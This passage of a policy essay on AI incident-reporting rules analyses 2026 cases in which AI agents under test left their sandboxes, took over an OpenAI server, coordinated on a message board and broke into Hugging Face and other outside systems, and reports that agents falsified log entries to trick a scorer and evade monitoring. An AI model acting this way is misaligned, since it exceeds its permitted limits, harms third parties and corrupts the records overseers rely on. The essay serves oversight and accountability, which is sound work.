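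Public disclosures also suggest a manageable volume of reports. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and says about half the incidents reached an outside party. That pace would produce about 90 a year, 45 of them involving outsiders. The contributor's wider tally, which includes these incidents, is over 80. That would mean at least 240 a year if they all happened in those four months. Some incidents were found by searching old records, so the pace may fall, although better monitoring could raise it. For comparison, CISA anticipated around 210,000 reports by 2033 in its 2024 draft of the CIRCIA rule.

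The volume of reports is therefore a weak objection to reporting every known entry into a third party's systems, and probably to reporting every significant breach of an operator's limits. It is a much stronger objection to reporting everything that looks suspicious. The automated first stage of Anthropic's later search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but the search as a whole found only the four incidents the company already knew about.

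### Cost and the incentive not to look

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology. OpenAI made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, and it says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

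These costs come from monitoring and security, and writing a one-page report costs much less. Reporting still depends on monitoring, though, because an operator can't report a breach it never noticed. A low bar for reporting will therefore achieve little at a company that doesn't monitor its agents.

A more serious problem is that a low reporting threshold can reward operators for not looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its records although no victim had complained. If every discovery had required a report and perhaps led to an investigation, a company more worried about the consequences might not have read its transcripts. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar danger in laws that require a report only when a risk assessment finds something. Unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessment, the developer benefits from doing it badly or skipping it.

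OpenAI's proposed minimum standards for monitoring would also help here, because a duty to monitor would stop developers from avoiding reports by staying ignorant. That duty needs to be combined with a reporting duty like the one Arnold and Llerena propose, since neither is enough alone.

Another drawback of a trigger based on an operator's own limits is that a developer with strict rules will breach them more often than one with loose rules. Counting implicit limits reduces this problem. A regulator could reduce it further by setting a few limits for everyone, such as a ban on contact with any outside system that the test plan does not name.

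### Severity levels and pooled reports

Lawmakers could set more than one threshold, asking for very little information about most events and much more about serious ones. Arnold and Llerena support this approach, and would use today's narrow legal categories to trigger only the more burdensome disclosures. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on systems in other fields to argue for mixing types of reporting, before the incidents of 2026. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has also recommended covering near misses.

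A tiered system needs a way to rank events. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses. They suggest considering what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a common scoring method to future work. Until there is one, two developers could score the same event quite differently.

Other fields have published scales that AI regulators could borrow from. CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System scores incidents from 0 to 100 on factors such as the effect on services, the information lost and how far into a network the intruder got. It was built around damage to the victim, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and harmed nobody would probably score low.

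The international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7, handles near misses better. It rates both harm to people and the environment and failures of the layers of protection that prevent accidents. A fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation, but it rates a 3 because it knocked out safety systems. Three is the highest rating an event can get on those grounds alone.

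An AI scale could likewise rate incidents by how many protections failed and what finally stopped the agent. AISI's blocked attack would rate fairly high, because only a human reviewer kept the malicious code from reaching the project's users. OpenAI's server takeover would also rate fairly high, because agents got around their restrictions and staff let the run continue after an alert. A single misconfiguration that no agent used would rate low.

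Operators could combine the low-rated events into regular totals. Arnold and Llerena would let companies pool and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. Aviation has long collected near-miss reports in confidence. The federal guidance already asks operators to voluntarily share information about near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Hoefer expects a large collection of reports to show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

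Along with its totals, an operator would have to report the number of runs, whether the agents had internet access, what it counted and how it searched. Otherwise officials would get more figures that can't be compared, like Anthropic's and AISI's.

Pooling can also hide an urgent warning. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might have been counted as one near miss in a quarterly total, and that total would probably have reached the government after the break-in at Hugging Face. Regulators could require an individual report whenever the same kind of near miss happens twice. That rule would have covered the message board, which OpenAI's staff found twice, but only if somebody at the company had connected the two sightings.

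## How quickly should a report be made, and when does the clock start?

The event that starts a time limit can matter more than its length. If OpenAI had been given 15 days to report, starting when its staff first saw agents using the internet without permission, the deadline would have been 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 24-hour limit starting when OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents would have expired on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

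### Four places to start

A clock that starts when the agent acts is the hardest to manipulate, but an operator that hasn't noticed the incident can miss the deadline. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April. A fifteen-day deadline would have passed by 15 May at the latest, more than two months before Anthropic looked for such incidents.

Starting the clock at first suspicion gives the earliest warning an operator could realistically give, but also the most false alarms. Nobody would want a notice for every transcript that an automated search flags, so a person has to review an alert before it starts the clock. European data-protection authorities take roughly this approach in their GDPR guidance. They allow an organisation a short investigation after the first hint of a breach, and treat it as aware of the breach once it is reasonably certain that someone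 has compromised personal data.

Starting the clock at confirmation reduces mistaken reports, but the operator controls how fast it investigates, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. New York's test requires only enough information to reasonably believe that an incident happened. This standard falls between suspicion and confirmation, and leaves less room for delay than confirmation does.

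The last option is to start the clock at attribution, when the operator connects an incident to its own agent. This is usually also when the operator learns of the incident, because an operator that finds an intrusion in its agent's logs knows immediately whose agent it was. But OpenAI had read about the Hugging Face break-in days before it realised that its agents were responsible. An attribution clock gives the latest deadline to whichever operator is slowest to check. It does suit a victim that already knows about the attack and only needs to learn who was behind it.

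### OpenAI's deadlines

The table applies three limits from existing laws to five dates in OpenAI's case. It uses 26 May as the date of the late-May sighting.

| What happened | Type of start | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees agents using the internet without permission | First suspicion | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents using a server as a message board | Confirmed knowledge of misuse inside OpenAI | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
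| 5 July: responders find that agents took control of the server | Confirmed knowledge of a takeover inside OpenAI | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Occurrence | 12 July | 14 July | 26 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | Attribution | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Seven of the 15 deadlines fall before 11 July. These are all three limits counted from 26 May, and the 24-hour and 72-hour limits counted from 27 June or 5 July. If the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI met even the 24-hour limit, since it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI could therefore have complied with a 24-hour rule without warning Hugging Face before 11 July.

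Even the seven early deadlines would probably not have produced a report, because the on-call staff advised in June that the run could continue, and people who think that are unlikely to report it. A deadline that runs from May or June only works if the operator also has a duty to recognise what its staff have seen.

A report in May might not have mentioned Hugging Face either, because the team had noticed internet access, not an attack on a particular company. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, agents in a different research workload found six Hugging Face users' credentials on 26 May and used them to make changes on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in. Still, if someone had followed up the sighting by checking where else agents had gone that day, they might have found this activity and could have told Hugging Face about it six weeks before the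 attack.

It's hard to say how much an early warning would have helped. It might have shortened the July break-in without preventing it. Hugging Face could have replaced the credentials and watched for similar activity, but it could not have fixed flaws in its own software that nobody had yet discovered.

### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July. The 24-hour, 72-hour and 15-day limits would have expired on 25 July, 27 July and 8 August. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, too late for the 24-hour limit but just in time for the 72-hour one. It posted publicly on 30 July, well within 15 days.

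If the clock had started a day earlier, when Anthropic first found transcripts suggesting internet access, the 72-hour limit would have expired on Sunday and Anthropic would have missed it. Counting only business days would avoid this, but the victim's stolen passwords would still work over the weekend. Anthropic also failed to reach one of the three organisations in July. An operator can't guarantee that anybody will answer, so a limit on notification should require a prompt and serious attempt to make contact.

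The differences between reporting deadlines are small compared with the 84 to 113 days that passed between the earliest incident and the start of Anthropic's review. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have saved at most two days.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know what a team had seen in May, and OpenAI has not fully explained why. Its partial explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. OpenAI also admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Its two 26 August accounts differ slightly on how serious those weaknesses were: the technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says "should have".

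A reporting law needs a rule for deciding whether the company knew in May. Two lawsuits raise much the same question. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes a nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. California's complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether the company ignored the signs or missed them matters a great deal if the legal test is what its leaders actually knew.

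US health-privacy rules avoid much of this argument. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day that anyone in an organisation's workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI operators would have started OpenAI's clock in late May, if unauthorised internet access was itself reportable. This is somewhat harsh on a large company, where an engineer might see something odd and not realise what it means. But the company is much better placed than anyone outside to train its engineers and give them somewhere to report what they see.

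The clock can also fail to start because of how an operator classifies an agent's activity, as OpenAI's handling of the German wiki shows. The company later said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. SiliconANGLE explains that the Hugging Face breach went through OpenAI's conventional incident response and became public the next day, while the company classed the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Both cases involved agents acting on other people's websites without permission. Because the classification decided whether there was a deadline, a law should start the clock from what the agent did, regardless of which department handles the case.

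### Monitoring, keeping logs and reviewing past runs

All of these clocks depend on monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

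That claim is plausible, but it probably overstates the system's performance slightly. OpenAI improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so it was partly testing the system on a case it had already studied. An alert also achieves nothing if people let the run continue, as they did in June. When an alert is in the most severe category, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

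The 30-minute rule could also provide a usable start time for a reporting clock. If trained staff have reviewed a severe alert and can't rule it out, the operator has a reasonable suspicion and a record of exactly when it arose.

Stopping the run quickly would have helped Hugging Face more than a report. If the alert had come a little over a day before the break-in, a 24-hour reporting deadline would have fallen just before it and a 72-hour deadline after it. A pause within 30 minutes could have prevented the break-in. California alleges that OpenAI still has trouble stopping runs quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims in its complaint that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

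Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small sample is likely to miss rare events. A random 1% sample of the runs in its July review would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs with unauthorised access (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

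Monitoring will miss some cases, so operators also need to keep their logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, it would probably never have found the incident. Keeping logs for a year seems a sensible minimum, at least for runs in which an agent had tools and a possible route to the internet.

The agents must not be able to change the logs. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's agents tried to change them. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the records its graders and monitors see. If the agents had succeeded, they could have destroyed the evidence OpenAI needed for an accurate report.

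Finally, operators should have to review past runs on a schedule. Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to search, so the burden of a regular review looks reasonable. If each run had to be reviewed within 30 days, Anthropic would have had to review the January run by 2 March at the latest and the April runs by 30 May. OpenAI would have had to review the RubyGems runs of 11 and 12 May by 11 June, a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

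Such a rule shouldn't be limited to cybersecurity tests. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents that attacked RubyGems had been asked to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement is better designed in this respect, because it covers all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A review can still fail, as Anthropic's first one did when it overlooked the January run. So the duty should be to search competently and describe how the search was done, and finding nothing should not by itself count as a breach.

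### Speed and accuracy

Early reports are often wrong. In February 2024, the US health company UnitedHealth told investors that a suspected state-backed attacker had entered the systems of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. About a week later, it attributed the attack to a criminal ransomware group. That July, Change Healthcare gave the health regulator a placeholder figure of 500 people affected, but the eventual total was about 190 million.

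Companies can also overestimate the damage. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, said in March 2022 that an intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers, and lowered the figure to two the next month. In 2023 it underestimated a separate intrusion, first saying about 1% of its customers were affected, then finding that the intruder had taken contact details for nearly all the users of its support system.

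These prominent cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often early notices need correcting. But the mistakes were about who was responsible and how many people were affected. The companies were right that an intruder had got in, which is the most important thing to get right in a first notice.

This supports reporting in two stages. The operator first sends a short notice of what it knows, with anything uncertain marked, and later sends a full report. EU cybersecurity law already works this way, and the GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases. European guidance on the GDPR says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. An AI reporting law should say the same, because an operator that fears punishment for a false alarm will wait until it is certain.

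OpenAI's disclosures followed roughly this pattern. Its post of 21 July was short, and Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August. The five-week wait frustrated outsiders, but the report needed a long forensic investigation. If OpenAI had waited to publish everything at once, the public would not have known during those weeks whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

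Arnold and Llerena would require a rapid response only for a small number of the most severe incidents. They argue that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow longer deadlines, so that companies can concentrate on containing the problem. Where rapid reporting would interfere with containment, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over or officials ask for one.

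A responder who is trying to remove an agent from a server should not have to stop and write a full report of 30 pages. That is a weaker reason to delay the first notice, which might take someone outside the response team half an hour. It is weaker still as a reason to delay notifying a victim, because that can be part of the containment. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they still contacted Hugging Face the same day.

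In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Willison points out that OpenAI learned of its own role by asking Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. If OpenAI had waited to ask until it was sure that its agents were responsible, it would have taken longer to find out.

### Separate clocks for victims, authorities and the public

A single deadline would be too slow for victims or too fast for the public, so each should have its own.

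Operators should notify affected parties first. A limit of 24 hours seems right, starting when anyone at the operator has good reason to believe that an agent entered the party's system or used its accounts. An affected party can act on very little information, for example by changing passwords or disconnecting a server, and checking a false alarm takes it a few hours. OpenAI met this standard on 20 July. Anthropic would have had to make its calls on Saturday 25 July, which is inconvenient but possible for a company of its size.

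Authorities can wait slightly longer, because they usually can't repair the victim's systems. A 72-hour limit for a short notice would give the operator time to establish the basic facts and still let officials warn others whose systems might have the same fault. The limit should also apply to serious incidents inside the operator's own network, since those can precede an attack on somebody else, as the takeover of OpenAI's server did.

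A full report could follow after 30 days, with extensions for complex cases. A 30-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 19 August, a week before OpenAI finished its technical report, so some flexibility is reasonable. An operator that needs an extension should have to say what it is still investigating.

The deadline for public disclosure should run from when the operator has confirmed knowledge of the incident, and it should be longer than the deadline for confidential notice, perhaps 15 days. An operator can correct a confidential notice with a phone call, but many people who read a mistaken public statement will never see the correction. Publication can also help other attackers if the victim hasn't yet secured its systems. Fifteen days should be manageable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published their first accounts within a week of connecting the July disclosures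 to their agents.

OpenAI's voluntary rules, introduced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, are stricter than this for simple cases and looser for serious ones. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them. An open-ended investigation is reasonable, but the public should get a short notice while it continues, because otherwise the most serious incidents could stay unpublished the longest.

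The framework is still an improvement on what OpenAI did before. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. One of the six incidents it published in September happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In that case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file, and OpenAI took more than ten months to publish the incident even though it needed little investigation. By mid-November, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had published 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told state investigators about more than 80.

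## Who should be told, and what should they be told?

An operator should first tell whoever can still limit the damage. That is usually the affected party, then the maker of any flawed software, the firms that host or help to run the agent, and the police. The operator should next tell authorities and other developers, because they can stop the same thing happening elsewhere. Independent investigators, legislators and the public need more detail but can wait longer for it. In 2026 operators generally told the large companies involved, but at least one smaller victim, RubyGems, apparently heard nothing for four months.

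### Affected parties

An affected party needs to know when the agent was in its systems, which accounts and machines the agent used, what the agent copied or changed, and whether the operator still has the copies. With that information, the affected party can lock the agent out, repair the damage and warn its users. It also needs the name of someone it can call back, because a stranger's message about an AI break-in looks a lot like fraud.

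Operators can easily overlook people who only have an account on a larger company's platform. According to OpenAI, its agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on 10 July and shared them with other agents. From 9 to 13 July they also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they broke into a system that a Modal customer had set up. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. That is reassuring for Modal's other customers, but the customer whose system the agents entered needed a separate warning.

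AISI sensibly worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with, and it also contacted other affected parties. A platform usually has its users' contact details when the operator doesn't, so operators should ask platforms to pass warnings on and check that they do.

When several organisations share a test, it can also be unclear who should notify the victim. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that "required steps have been taken to notify the affected parties", which doesn't specify who contacted them or when. Anthropic itself contacted the three organisations affected in its case. The organisation that holds the agent's logs is normally the best one to notify the victim because it can answer the victim's questions, but the partners should agree in writing, before the test starts, on who will do it.

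### When nobody can find or reach the affected party

Anthropic knew which organisation it had failed to reach in July. The owners of the 15 systems that ran software one of its models had put online may be harder to identify, because an operator may know only a system's network address. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic has since notified all affected parties, which is impressive if they include all 15 owners.

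An operator that has only a victim's internet address can ask the internet provider or hosting firm to forward a warning. If that fails, or if a known victim hasn't answered within a day, the operator should go to a national cybersecurity agency. In the United States, CISA can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns an online system with a known flaw so that it can warn them, but only if it believes the system is related to critical infrastructure.

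The last resort is a public notice. US health-privacy rules already require one when an organisation lacks contact details for ten or more people affected by a breach. The organisation must post the notice on its website for 90 days or place it in major media, and set up a free telephone line. An AI operator could similarly publish the name of the harmful software, the hour when it was available and instructions for checking whether a computer had run it. Victims could then identify themselves, which is more useful than a statement that the operator tried to find them.

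### Software makers, hosts and evaluation partners

A software maker can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July about the flaw that agents had used to take control of its server, one day after its responders found the takeover. RubyGems was both a victim and the maker of the flawed software, but OpenAI did not tell it about the flaw, so it could not help itself or its users until it fixed the flaw for other reasons.

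Evaluation partners can quickly find other cases of the same mistake, as happened in late July. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI says Irregular notified it two days later of an incident involving OpenAI's models. Both incidents happened because the models had internet access after being told they had none. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's quick warning to OpenAI makes it more likely that it also warned Meta, though neither company has confirmed this.

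The partner may also be the only one who can see that two incidents are connected. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target in one test shared its name with a real domain. Anthropic had reported the same coincidence. If both developers used the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same website, and neither developer could have known that from its own logs.

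### The police

Hugging Face told the police about the break-in before it knew who was responsible. When an operator learns that its agent caused an incident the victim has already reported, it should promptly tell the investigators so they don't waste time looking for a criminal. Police can also order companies to preserve evidence and can request records held abroad. Arnold and Llerena suggest that policymakers may need to start asking developers how quickly they alerted law enforcement.

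Operators don't need to call the police about every out-of-scope action. A call makes sense if someone may be in danger, if stolen data may have reached other people, or if a victim has already made a complaint. If a software maintainer rejected the attempt and nobody was harmed, a report to an authority is probably enough.

### Which authority should receive reports

Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it leads to, and that a report left inside a state agency with limited powers costs money without achieving much. The table compares four kinds of authority that could receive reports.

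| Authority | Expertise | Powers | Ability to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office (California) | Disasters, with some cybersecurity staff | Receives reports, but the Attorney General enforces the law | May pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
| National cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Intrusions, software flaws and helping victims | Limited subpoena power now; compulsory reports once CIRCIA's rule takes effect | Issues public alerts, warns victims directly and works with foreign agencies |
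| AI security institute (the UK's AISI) | The abilities and behaviour of advanced models | No statutory power over developers | Works with developers, the rest of government and institutes abroad |
| EU AI Office | Supervision of the most capable models | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines | May share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

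The first notice should go to the national cybersecurity agency, because the most useful thing an authority can do in the first hours is warn other potential victims. These agencies issue such warnings every day, while an emergency office or AI institute would probably have to ask one of them for help.

However, a cybersecurity agency might treat the case as an ordinary intrusion and miss what it reveals about the model, so the agency should send a copy to the national AI institute the same day. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The full report should go to whichever regulator can demand more information, such as the EU AI Office. The operator shouldn't have to write a separate report for each body, especially while it is still containing the incident.

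But no US federal law yet requires developers to send such reports to CISA, so states will remain the main recipients of compulsory reports for now. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models. They find this confusing, since those disclosures may be the most relevant to national security. A state that lacks the staff to assess a report should at least be able to send it to someone who can.

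AISI is also a poor choice as the only recipient because it is an operator itself, and another authority needs to receive reports about its own tests. In July it did involve others. A comment on Schneier's blog summarising AISI's technical report lists the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre and National Cyber Security Centre, GitHub, the models' developers and CAISI. AISI may also hesitate to criticise developers because it depends on them for voluntary access to their models, although there is no sign that it hesitated here.

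### Incidents that cross borders

When an incident crosses borders, an operator could spend its first day working out which countries' rules apply. The AISI incident involved a British government test, two American companies' models and an American platform. According to the same reader, one agent signed off in Danish when writing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States.

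Reporting would be simpler if the operator reported once, in the country where it is based, and that country's authority informed the others. EU countries already do something similar under NIS2, which requires an authority that receives a report to tell other affected member states without undue delay. There is no general equivalent between the EU and the United States. The AI Act permits the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator, but only after they have agreed how to protect it. Governments should make those agreements before an incident requires them.

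The operator should still contact victims abroad directly. A company in Denmark, for example, could then change its passwords immediately instead of waiting for a message to pass through two governments.

### Other developers and the Paris Call

Another developer can use a warning to search its own records, as Anthropic did after reading OpenAI's blog post. A private alert could lead to such a search sooner, if it included what to look for. An alert about Irregular's tests, for example, could have prompted every client to check whether models in those tests had reached the internet since January.

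The large developers already have a way to exchange such alerts. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But any alert OpenAI may have sent that way in July was not what led Anthropic to search. The agreement also won't help a contractor or a smaller developer unless somebody passes the warning on.

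On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's copy of the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

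The declaration's signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the details are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The declaration sets no deadline and does not name an office to receive alerts. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, according to Stanciuc, and the criticism is fair for its reporting provisions.

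The signatories want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. This could still be useful, because the phrase could cover events like the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. But they describe sharing among companies and governments. Hugging Face would benefit as an AI company and a signatory, while a victim like the book wholesaler would find out only if someone passed the information on.

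### Legislators and the public

Legislators can change the law and ask questions that a company would prefer not to answer. They need to know about patterns and delays more than technical details. In 2026, much of what they knew came from the news. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the attack by Muse Spark 1.1. Her description of the incident cites Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC. She asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency, and if so which one, when and with what information. Senators help to oversee the government, so they should be able to find out whether it knows about an incident without asking the company.

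State legislators probably relied on the same public information about the Hugging Face break-in as everyone else. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws responded to the break-in by jointly calling on AI companies to negotiate an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). As far as is known, their laws had not produced a report on it.

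Public disclosure reaches researchers, customers and other victims, some of whom will notice what officials miss. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach. Schneier welcomed AISI's decision to publish the exact prompt it had given its agents; OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs. His readers could see that AISI had told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. Public accounts can leave out details that would help another attacker, but a prompt like this one is unlikely to help.

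### A model report

Several lists of what a report should contain already exist. The EU's Code of Practice lists the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response, the root cause and any related patterns such as near misses. It does not explicitly include how the developer detected the incident or how long detection took. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor that uses AI to generate entries from news articles. Its entry *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* records the industry, the kind of victim, the type of harm and the model's task. Those categories help with counting incidents but would not help an engineer prevent similar ones.

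The questions in Arnold and Llerena's article go further. Some come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, who asked how hard it was to escape OpenAI's sandbox, what pressures the prompt created, how the models differed from public versions, and how hard they were to stop. The others are about the company's conduct, including whether it had seen similar incidents, how quickly it told the victim, and on what terms it would restart testing. Blunt Rochester asked Meta many of the same questions. She also asked whether the task was solvable, who could approve reduced safeguards, and which other systems the model could plausibly have reached.

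The model report below combines these questions. Its last column gives the answers for the invented bookshop test, assuming the security firm forgot to pass the plan's limits on to its agent.

| Field | What the operator should write | Bookshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope as written | The exact wording of the permitted targets, actions, network limits and times | Tests of the bookshop's web server only, Monday to Thursday nights |
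| Instructions and safeguards | The full prompt, the model and version, any protections switched off and who approved that, and whether the task was solvable | The prompt did not include the plan's limits |
| What the agent did | Each out-of-scope action with its time and target, including failed attempts | Entered the wholesaler's database on Tuesday night and copied records |
| Detection | Who or what noticed, and whether monitoring worked as intended | An engineer read the logs on Friday morning; no automatic alert |
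| Delays | Dates of occurrence, detection, attribution and notification, with a reason for each gap | More than two days to detection, because nobody read the logs sooner |
| Effects | Systems, data and people affected, and whether any harm is continuing | Records of 400 customers copied; no sign of changes |
| Earlier signs | Similar events, alerts or staff warnings, and what the operator did about them | None found in the logs of earlier tests |
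| Remedies | What the operator stopped, repaired or deleted, and its conditions for restarting | Testing suspended until every prompt contains the full plan |
| Still unknown | Open questions and when the operator expects to answer them | Whether the agent sent the records anywhere else |

An operator could limit the first notice to what the agent did, the effects and what is still unknown. The other fields can follow in the full report.

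The exact scope and prompt matter because a summary can hide the cause. An operator might write that its agent "ignored its instructions" when those instructions never mentioned the internet. Whether the task was solvable also matters, because AISI thinks near-impossible tasks, like the ones its faulty prompts created, push models towards more transgressive solutions. But AISI also found that some agents behaved this way when they had everything they needed, so an impossible task is only part of the explanation.

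Operators will find the field for earlier signs the most uncomfortable. OpenAI's post of 21 July did not mention the message board that its staff had noticed in May and June. A mandatory field would make an omission harder to excuse as an oversight, and a false answer would clearly break the law. Operators could still give incomplete answers.

Blunt Rochester also asked Meta for complete transcripts. A legislator would struggle to use them, because such transcripts can be extremely long. It would be more practical to require the operator to preserve them and give them to an official or investigator who asks.

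### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Outsiders need some way to check an operator's report, because the operator may want to seem less careless than it was. It could also benefit from making its models seem powerful, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt.

The most detailed outside check so far comes from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and worked with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual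 agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, and at first it provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied another set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first. The investigators significantly revised their findings as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more access, but the revisions also show how incomplete a quick review of records chosen by the operator can be.

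Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to test tasks. Many of the agents already believed that their own tasks were impossible. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that was looking for information about the scoring.

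They also learned that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group.

For anyone relying on an operator's logs, the most important finding is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI said that the attempts it saw had not altered its records. That may be compatible with this finding if OpenAI meant changes to existing entries, since Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that the logs were entirely accurate.

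In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for wanting to alter records was always to trick the scorer rather than people. This would help OpenAI under California's deception category.

### The limits of their access

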